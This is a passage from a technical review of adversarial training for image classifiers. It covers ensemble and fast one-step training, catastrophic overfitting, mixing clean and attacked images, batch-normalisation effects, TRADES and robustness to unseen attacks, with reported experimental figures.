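Ensemble training gave almost no protection against attackers with full access to the model. Tramèr and colleagues reported that multi-step and random-start attacks succeeded about as often as they had against ordinary one-step training. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) later tested an ensemble-trained Inception v3 with attacks that pushed images towards a chosen wrong class, using up to ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The model's accuracy was 1.3% in the worst case, about the same as one-step training gives.

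Kannan and colleagues also found a much stronger transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues had built their test images on models with ordinary or one-step training, while Kannan and colleagues used a model trained on multi-step attacks with their own method, logit pairing, which penalises differences between a model's class scores on clean and attacked images. Images built on this model lowered the ensemble-trained Inception v3's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) found that logit pairing is a weak defence, with 0.1% accuracy at 16/255. The transfer result still holds, because a source model only needs to produce images that fool the target.

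The choice of source model mattered on CIFAR-10 too. Na and colleagues trained their own ensemble-trained network and attacked it at ε = 16 with multi-step images built on other networks. It had 77.9% accuracy when the source was an ordinary network and 55.8% when the source was a second ensemble-trained network. As with Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, the protection was weaker against an attacker who knew the training method. (On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues had found that images built on one of their ensemble-trained models did not transfer well to another.)

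Attack methods also improved. Kurakin and colleagues' multi-step attacks transferred poorly partly because they used a simple version. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) added a running sum of past gradients, which steadies the direction of each step, and reported that adversarially trained models were vulnerable to the transferred images. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared many such attacks on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. When images were transferred from a ResNet-50 to an undefended Inception v3, the success rate was 32.8% for FGSM, 17.7% for the basic multi-step attack, 37.4% with momentum and 81.9% for a later method called GRA. The budget and models were the same each time, so a future attack can easily be much stronger than the one-step attacks used in ensemble training.

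Later attacks have largely defeated the three models that Tramèr and colleagues released. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports success rates of 89.5% and 90.0% against the two Inception v3 models and 82.5% against Inception ResNet v2, using images built on ordinary Inception v3 and v4 models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports 92.8% to 98.5% against a group of adversarially trained models that includes these three. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the original error rates of 27% to 34%, because the test images differ. But all three models had trained on one-step adversarial examples from a frozen Inception v3, and this did not protect them from better attacks built partly on the same architecture.

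## Making one-step training work, and what it costs

At moderate perturbation budgets, one-step training can come close to the robustness of PGD training, although its earlier failures made it seem that training with an attack that takes little compute must give a weak defence. It can also lose all of that robustness within a fraction of an epoch, and much of the later research is about preventing this collapse.

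### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, cut the cost of the attack by reusing gradients. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the parameters θ can also produce the gradient for the image. Their method works like this:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients for both θ and the images.
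3. Update θ, move each value of δ by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, and cut δ back to the budget.
4. Do this m times on the same batch, then carry δ over to the next one.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, a wide CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was 46.82%, compared with 45.84% for the PGD-trained network. With m = 2, accuracy under attack was only 33.92%, though clean accuracy was higher (91.45%, compared with 85.96% for m = 8).

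The perturbation is always slightly out of date because the gradient used to change it was computed before the latest update to θ, but this evidently did little harm here.

### FGSM from a random start

Each step of the free method is an FGSM step, yet ordinary FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, suspected that the starting point made the difference. The free method starts from a perturbation left over from other images, which should be little better than noise. They therefore tried starting FGSM from actual noise:

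1. Change each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the new image and move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut any change larger than ε back to the limit, and train on the result.

With ε = 8 and α = 10, a pixel that starts at +5 and moves up ends at the limit of +8, and one that starts at −6 and moves up ends at +4. An earlier random-start attack by Tramèr and colleagues left each pixel either unchanged or at the limit, and training on it had failed.

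The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The test was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, except for the 2017 network, which Mądry and colleagues had tested with 20 steps and no restarts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, α = 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
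| FGSM from a random start, α = 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| 7-step PGD, 2017 version | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |
| 7-step PGD, fast-training techniques | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A random start raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.01%, and a slightly larger step added another two points. Doubling the original step size to 16 brought accuracy under PGD back to zero. Early stopping restored much of the robustness in the failed runs but lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points. This method checks PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and ends the run when it suddenly drops.

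A test on MNIST makes it less likely that gradient masking also explains these results. Wong and colleagues trained small networks whose exact robustness they could compute with integer programming, which doesn't depend on gradients. At ε = 0.1, the verified accuracy was 96.8% after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

### Where the time saving comes from

Training the 2017 PGD network took 408 times as long as random-start FGSM training and gave about the same robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues got most of this speedup from a smaller network and two techniques from a competition for fast training, rather than from the change of attack. One technique was a cyclic learning rate, which rises from zero to a maximum and falls back, so training needs far fewer epochs. The other was mixed-precision arithmetic, which does many of the calculations with 16-bit numbers.

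The same changes cut PGD training from 4,966 minutes to 68.8, a factor of 72, and the resulting network was 4.6 points more robust than the FGSM-trained one. Switching from PGD to FGSM cut the time by only a further factor of 5.7. That figure overstates the effect of changing the attack, since the timings suggest the PGD run had about ten more epochs.

The gap is smaller still if both methods only have to reach 45% robust accuracy. FGSM took 6.3 minutes and PGD took 17.5. PGD took about four times as long per epoch, consistent with the K + 1 rule, but needed 10 epochs instead of 15. The free method needed 80 epochs and took 17.4 minutes, so it no longer had an advantage over PGD.

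On ImageNet, random-start FGSM took 12 hours on four graphics cards and the free method took 52. Under PGD, random-start FGSM had 43.43% accuracy at 2/255 and 30.18% at 4/255, while the free method had 43.28% and 31.08%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a collapse that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy looks normal until it happens. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack had been nearly as effective as PGD.

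They measured the change in the loss surface with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, in which case FGSM finds the worst input. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the clean image gave almost no information about the gradient nearby.

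Small networks can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same pattern in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such filters in deep networks.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse between epochs by saving the network every 25 batches. The main drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, and so did accuracy under a three-step PGD attack, which reached 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. A developer who checks for collapse with a short PGD attack could therefore miss it. The directions of the training attack and a PGD attack began to diverge 200 to 300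 batches before the collapse, which is one warning sign.

Pan argues that the weights drift because the training loss barely changes along the way. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the network's robustness. The change in loss may matter more than 7.5% suggests, because the training used strong label smoothing, which replaces the all-or-nothing label with a softer target and so gives even a perfect model a high loss. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, accuracy on the training attack doubled at the collapse, which suggests that training can push the weights toward collapse.

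Other explanations focus on what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a planted trigger. This fits with label leaking, where the FGSM pattern would be the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that collapsed networks had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. It compared networks from before and after the collapse, so the loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

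### Why a random start only delays the collapse

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every pixel in PGD training to change by exactly ε, which removes much of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so this kind of variety was not essential.

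Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. The random shift and the gradient step sometimes point in opposite directions and partly cancel out. The average squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

For α = 1.25ε, the square root of this is 0.89ε, or about 7 levels when ε is 8. The gradient is a better guide over this shorter distance because the linear approximation is more accurate. For α = 2ε, the formula gives ε, the same length as an FGSM perturbation, and training with that step size collapsed.

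If a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, plain FGSM with a step of 7 should do as well. It did, reaching 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with a full step of 8, all with early stopping.

The benefit disappears as the budget grows, because the perturbation gets longer again. Without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the random-start network had 0% accuracy under PGD. Training with a larger budget than the test uses does not provide a safety margin. When de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, raised the training budget of random-start FGSM from 8/255 to 12/255 and kept the test budget at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 46.08% to 0.0%.

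### GradAlign and N-FGSM

*SORA* (2026) sorts many of the repairs into methods that add randomness, methods that add a penalty to the loss and methods that adapt the size of the attack step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign is a penalty. It adds

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

to the training loss, where η is random noise within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier one-pixel example, a small ripple made the slope at the clean value point the wrong way. The slope has the opposite sign at seven-eighths of the points within the budget, and at each of them the cosine is −1 and the penalty is 2λ. Training would therefore push the network to remove the ripple.

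GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255. De Jorge and colleagues tested it at 8/255 and measured 48.14% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. But training with GradAlign requires differentiating through a gradient, so it takes about three times as long as FGSM training.

De Jorge and colleagues found a repair that takes much less compute, N-FGSM. It adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, then takes an FGSM step of ε, and does not clip the result to the budget. At ε = 8, a training image can therefore differ from the original by up to 24 levels per pixel. Clipping would undo part of the gradient step and leave the perturbation closer to pure noise.

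N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign in most of the reported tests with a third of the computation. But the noise has to be large enough for the step size. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave zero. On ImageNet at 6/255, accuracy under PGD was 0.08% for plain FGSM training, 16.49% with a random start and 17.12% with N-FGSM. At 4/255, all three methods avoided collapse and their accuracies were within about a percentage point of each other.

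These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start works only by shortening the perturbation. If the noise and the gradient step are roughly independent, a typical N-FGSM change is about 1.5ε per pixel, larger than FGSM's, yet training does not collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface stayed smooth, much as it does with GradAlign, so strong noise may act as an indirect smoothness penalty.

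### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that a few "abnormal" training examples, whose loss falls when the attack tries to raise it, appear before the collapse. Its method, AAER, penalises changes in these examples with little extra computation. The thesis reports that this eliminates collapse and improves robustness. In an independent comparison, however, a version of AAER with added noise had 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, slightly below N-FGSM's 47.8%. That comparison, Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), tested more than twenty methods using the same networks and training settings.

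LIET, published in 2025, removes label information during training and was one of the strongest methods in the benchmark. Pan, who helped develop LIET, later proposed a different repair, which acts on the weights. Many training procedures keep a running average of the weights, and in the benchmark each batch contributes 0.05% to it. The weights from a collapse that takes 75 batches therefore make up less than 4% of the average. In Pan's experiment, the averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD while the network being trained collapsed.

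After every epoch, Pan's method measures the network's accuracy on held-out images attacked with 10-step PGD. If that accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the method replaces the weights with their average over training and continues. Its training also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none of the four runs with them did. The resets did not fix plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights drifted along with the current ones.

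### How close one-step training comes to PGD

Pan and Yao's benchmark gives the fairest comparison at 8/255. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and a similar network on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, and training time for CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
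| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| Free | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 33 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The claim that they surpass it relies mostly on a comparison with PGD without weight averaging, which is a poor baseline because the one-step methods used averaging. LIET is within half a point of PGD with averaging on all three datasets and takes less than half the time, but its clean accuracy is lower by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 points on CIFAR-100. Pan's reset method matched PGD training on CIFAR-10 (50.45%) and slightly beat it on CIFAR-100 (27.15%) with roughly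 half the computation.

One-step training still needs a multi-step attack to check its results. The benchmark selects the network from the epoch with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images, which is why plain FGSM training does not score zero. Even that check can fail, as the results for ELLE, which encourages a linear loss, show. On CIFAR-10, ELLE averaged 50.7% under 10-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The AutoAttack figures would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

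At budgets up to about 6/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found little difference between the methods they tested, including plain FGSM. At larger budgets, PGD training is more robust. De Jorge and colleagues found that ten-step PGD training was more robust than both N-FGSM and GradAlign, by a margin that grew with the budget. They also found that two-step PGD training could collapse. At 16/255, random-start FGSM with early stopping had 22.24% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

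## How the share of clean data affects robustness

Measuring how clean images affect robustness requires keeping the attack fixed and changing only the proportion of clean images. Kurakin and colleagues did this on ImageNet by varying the number of attacked images in each batch of 32. They used their one-step least-likely-class attack for both training and testing.

| Attacked images per batch | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
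|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

In an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, attacking four images per batch gave most of the gain in accuracy under a one-step attack, without lowering clean accuracy. If those images had the usual weight of 0.3, they made up only about 4% of the loss. Going from 16 attacked images to all 32 added 0.4 points at ε = 16 but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, so the researchers settled on half. The experiment shows how few attacked images a model needs to learn to resist that attack. But a model can resist a one-step attack without being robust, so the results are little evidence of how much clean data can be used in training a robust model.

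### The same test with PGD

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, ran the experiment with a much stronger attack. They trained ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, on ImageNet, using an attack with ε = 16 that took 30 PGD steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The baseline used equal numbers of clean images and attacked copies in each batch. They trained other models with some or all of the clean images removed and every attacked copy kept, then tested the models with up to 2,000 PGD steps.

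| Clean images kept | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (equal mix) | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% (attacked only) | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

Removing all the clean images raised accuracy under the longest attack by 18.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 15.7 points. Accuracy under attack did not rise steadily as clean images were removed, since the model that kept 60% of them did worse than the equal mix. Xie and Yuille report one figure per setting, so part of that dip could be due to chance.

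The equal mix was ahead by almost four points at ten steps, so a ten-step test would have led to the opposite conclusion. The equal mix's accuracy was still falling between 500 and 2,000 steps, from 26.6% to 20.9%, so its true robustness is probably below 20.9%. The model trained only on attacked images had levelled off, with 39.6% at 500 steps and 39.2% at 2,000.

The harm from clean images also depended heavily on the training attack. The next table gives accuracy under 2,000-step PGD for models trained with attacks of different lengths:

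| Training steps | Equal mix | Attacked only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 20.9% | 39.2% |

Cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered robustness by only 3.3 points when training used no clean images, but it removed all robustness when clean images were included. So the effect of attack strength depends on whether clean images are used, and a model trained on both clean and adversarial images needs a much stronger training attack to be as robust as one trained only on adversarial images.

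### The batch-normalisation explanation

Xie and Yuille blame batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each feature using its average and spread across the batch, then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. At test time, it uses running averages from training instead of the current batch's statistics.

They hypothesise that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions, so averages over a mixed batch fit neither. If a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, a half-and-half batch averages 2, and normalisation leaves the clean images mostly below zero and the attacked images mostly above it. The later layers then have to handle both ranges.

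To test this, Xie and Yuille gave the network two sets of batch-normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared all the other weights. They also tried group normalisation, which computes its averages within each image rather than across the batch.

| Training | Normalisation | Clean | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Batch | 78.9% | – |
| Attacked only | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
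| Equal mix | Batch, shared | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| Equal mix | Batch, separate, using the attacked set | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Equal mix | Batch, separate, using the clean set | 79.3% | – |
| Equal mix | Group | 67.5% | 39.0% |

With separate layers, the mixed model was nearly as robust as a model trained without clean images, even though its training still used just as many clean images as before. Mixing in clean images therefore does not have to greatly reduce robustness.

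The defender has to choose one set of layers for each input without knowing whether someone has altered it. Using the layers for attacked images on every input is safe, but clean accuracy is then only 2.1 points higher than with training on attacked images alone. Using the layers for clean images gives high clean accuracy, but later tests on CIFAR-10 showed that it gives almost no robustness. A detector could choose between the two sets, but an attacker could then try to fool the detector too.

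Xie and Yuille's model trained with group normalisation on both clean and attacked images had 5.2 points more clean accuracy than their model trained only on attacked images, and almost the same robustness. They don't report a group-normalised model trained only on attacked images, so the improvement may come from the normalisation rather than the clean data. They also tested robustness only with PGD. Levi and Kontorovich (2024) note in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* that NoFrost, a later method that removes batch normalisation altogether, was weaker under AutoAttack.

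Mixed training sometimes worked with shared batch normalisation. Xie and Yuille found that it withstood long attacks on ImageNet at ε = 8, and they cite earlier evidence that it works on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suggest that clean and attacked images differ less in these easier settings.

### Different distributions or different tasks?

In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this explanation. Separate batch-normalisation layers change both the averages and the learned scale and shift. The researchers isolated these two effects on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on equal mixes of clean and attacked images, using ten-step PGD. The table gives results for the settings meant for attacked images.

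| What the network keeps separate | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 7.0% | 93.7% | 0.5% |
| Averages, scale and shift | 82.8% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 23.1% |
| Scale and shift only | 81.9% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 23.4% |
| Averages only | 85.5% | 43.0% | 55.9% | 10.6% |

Using a separate scale and shift gave nearly the full benefit at both perturbation budgets (8/255 and 16/255), even with shared averages. Using only separate averages worked at 8/255 but much less well at 16/255.

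Zhang and colleagues also swapped the averages, normalising attacked images with averages from clean ones and the reverse. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 was 22.4% with the swap and 22.5% without it. If averages from the wrong kind of image were the problem, the swap should have lowered accuracy substantially. Xie and Yuille had plotted large differences between the two sets of averages, but Zhang and colleagues traced most of the difference to the separate scales and shifts. With the same scale and shift, clean and attacked images had very similar averages.

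They propose instead that the network has two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, and needs some separate parameters for each. In support of this, a network with shared batch normalisation but two final classification layers reached 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255. This idea fits the evidence better than the original explanation, but it doesn't explain how the shared network fails. The ordinary mixed network had 49.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 and 7.0% under AutoAttack, a gap that suggests gradient masking.

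That 7.0% may not be typical. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of network on the same dataset, also with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and equal weights for clean and attacked images. Their mixed network had 40.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.4% for ordinary PGD training, and its clean accuracy was three points higher (87.3% against 84.3%). Their weight decay was seven times as strong as in the experiment that gave 7.0%, and their initial learning rate was lower. Either difference might matter, but neither paper tests this. Mixing at 8/255 can evidently reduce robustness by a few points or eliminate nearly all of it, depending on details of the training.

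### Mixed PGD batches and logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues had already argued for keeping clean images in PGD training. They reported that giving clean and attacked images equal weight worked better than solving the min-max problem directly, and said that the mix helped maintain clean accuracy, but they published no side-by-side figures. On ImageNet, their mixed model had a worst-case accuracy of only 3.9% at 16/255 across the attacks they tried, which used at most ten steps.

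Kannan and colleagues mainly proposed adding logit pairing, the penalty on differences in class scores, to this mixed loss. They claimed that this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 3.9% to 27.9%.

The claim did not hold under longer attacks. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* tested the released model with up to 1,000 PGD steps towards random wrong classes, which reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Even raising the steps from 20 to 100 in the developers' own test code lowered accuracy significantly. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

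The critique also notes that logit pairing differs from PGD training in two ways. It keeps a loss on clean images, and its training attack aims for a particular wrong class instead of the highest loss. Neither difference necessarily prevents robustness, since Xie and Yuille also used targeted attacks to train their model on attacked images alone.

Xie and Yuille's version of logit pairing helps explain the failure. With a ten-step training attack and settings close to the original ones, accuracy was 38.1% under ten-step PGD and 2.1% under 2,000-step PGD. They then changed the settings one by one, and only lengthening the training attack made a large difference. Increasing it from 10 steps to 30 raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 3.3% to 23.0%, which was only 2.1 points better than the plain mix of clean and adversarial examples. With separate batch-normalisation layers, logit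 pairing reduced robustness by three points.

### TRADES

Mixed training asks the model to give the correct label for both versions of an image. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, asks for the correct label on the clean image and a stable prediction around it. Its loss is

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)),

where p(x) is the model's set of class probabilities for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much stability counts.

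A model can fail under attack in two ways. It can misclassify the clean image, or it can classify the clean image correctly but change its prediction after an allowed perturbation. Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 misclassified 15.7% of clean images, and AutoAttack made it misclassify about another 40%. TRADES targets the first kind of error with the first term of its loss and the second kind with the KL term.

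Wang and colleagues show how this relates to plain mixing by writing the mixed loss as

clean loss + β · (attacked loss − clean loss).

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, β = ½ gives the equal mix, and β = 1 cancels the clean loss, leaving only the loss on attacked images. TRADES replaces the difference in brackets with the KL term, which doesn't use the correct label. Suppose a model for a two-class problem gives the correct class a probability of 20% on both the clean and attacked versions of an image. The mixed loss penalises the error on both. In TRADES, the KL term is zero because the two predictions are the same, so only the clean loss penalises the mistake. A model can also lower the KL term by becoming less confident on clean images, which is one way a large β can hurt clean accuracy.

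Zhang and colleagues added a KL term to their mixed loss at 16/255. With shared batch normalisation, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 23.6%, slightly higher than with separate layers. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.9%, but was still seven points higher than with separate layers. This approach added no parameters to the network, and the defender did not have to choose anything at test time.

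TRADES does not always beat simpler training. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, TRADES with β = 1 performed about the same as the equal mix on ResNet-18, with 87.9% clean accuracy and 40.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. On a wider network, it reached 49.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.1% for PGD training and 44.8% for the equal mix, and had nearly the same clean accuracy as PGD training. In *FrameShield* (2025), which detects unusual events in video, TRADES had slightly higher clean accuracy than standard adversarial training but was noticeably less robust on every dataset.

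### Attacked images as a way to raise clean accuracy

AdvProp, a 2019 method from Cihang Xie and colleagues, trains on clean and attacked images, with separate batch-normalisation layers for each. Because robustness isn't the goal, it uses only the layers for clean images at test time. The attacked images serve as extra training data for the shared weights.

Xie and Yuille's mixed ResNet-152 reached 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the 78.9% from ordinary training. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier lost 0.8 points when they mixed one-step attacks into ImageNet training with shared normalization layers. AdvProp sacrifices robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment at 8/255, its clean set of normalization layers gave 94.9% clean accuracy but 0.1% under AutoAttack.

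*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) obtained a similar benefit with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them together with a "classification token", a learned vector used for the final prediction. The network had one such token for clean images and another for attacked images, and shared everything else. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.12 points to 83.76%, without separate batch averages. After training, a developer can adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy by using a weighted average of the two tokens.

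### How much of the trade-off is avoidable?

Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes two explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness conflict under certain data distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to non-robust features. The robust classifier in the earlier two-feature example had to ignore a non-robust feature, and no mix of clean and adversarial examples could have avoided that.

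But part of the loss of clean accuracy in real networks is avoidable. Xie and Yuille took the model trained only on attacked images and readjusted just its batch-normalisation layers on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, so the rest of the network had kept much of the information needed for clean images. They don't report how much robustness the model kept. When they adjusted the same layers of an ordinary network on attacked images, its accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%.

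The trade-off does not depend on batch normalisation either. Vision transformers usually normalise each input separately instead, but *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) still describes a noticeable drop in clean accuracy as a frequent result of adversarial training.

Several recent methods separate clean and attacked data in other ways. Levi and Kontorovich double the number of classes, so that "cat" and "attacked cat" have different labels during training. At test time, either label counts as "cat". On CIFAR-10 this gave 95.01% clean accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. They say their goal is significant robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, rather than matching the most robust models.

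Wang and colleagues train two copies of the network, one on clean images and one on attacked images. A third network holds a running average of both copies' weights. Later in training, the method periodically resets both copies to this average to keep them from diverging too far. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the averaged network had 89.1% clean accuracy and 46.1% under AutoAttack, better on both measures than their equal mix and their PGD training. On ImageNet at 4/255 with ResNet-50, the gains over PGD training were smaller, at 1.5 points on clean images and 0.9 under AutoAttack.

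Some of this improvement probably comes from averaging the weights rather than separating the data. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging alone raised a PGD-trained ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by about six points, while Wang and colleagues' method gained less than two points over PGD training. A fair test would compare their method's clean and robust accuracy with that of PGD training that also uses averaged weights.

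## Attacks not seen in training

A common judgement is that simple adversarial training fails against unseen attacks and that PGD training holds up better. Whether this is right depends on what "unseen" means, and papers use the word for at least four situations:

- The attacker searches the same perturbation set with a better method, such as PGD against a model trained on FGSM.
- The attacker makes the same kind of change with a larger budget, such as 16/255 instead of 8/255.
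- The attacker measures the change in a different norm, for example by limiting its overall length (ℓ2) instead of the change to each pixel (ℓ∞).
- The attacker makes a different kind of change altogether, such as rotating or blurring the image, covering part of it with a patch or shifting its colours.

Researchers use the word "seen" loosely. In *Broad Adversarial Training with Data Augmentation in the Output Space*, for example, Worzyk and Yu trained with ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255 but called all ℓ∞ attacks "seen", including those with larger budgets that were not used in training.

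Min-max training should protect a model only against unseen attacks that search the same perturbation set more thoroughly, because the objective doesn't include changes outside that set. Even this protection requires a training attack that comes close to the highest loss in the set. FGSM often doesn't, which is why the accuracy of FGSM-trained models drops sharply under PGD.

The sets of changes allowed under different norms overlap. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by about 2.3 brightness levels. ℓ∞ training at 8/255 covers that change because it allows each value to move by up to 8 levels. But an attacker can instead put the whole ℓ2 change into one value and move it by about 128 levels, which is far outside the range used in training.

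### Larger budgets

Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained networks with 100-step PGD at a range of budgets. Below the training budget, accuracy was the same or higher, as expected. Above it, accuracy declined gradually on CIFAR-10 as the budget rose past 8/255, but dropped sharply on MNIST soon after 0.3.

They suspect that training tuned the filters in the MNIST network's first layer, which ignore pixel values below a threshold, to the perturbation budget. If the threshold is 0.3, brightening a black pixel to 0.29 has no effect, but brightening it to 0.35 sends a signal to the rest of the network. The defence is very effective up to the budget the developer chose but may be of little use just beyond it.

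### A different norm

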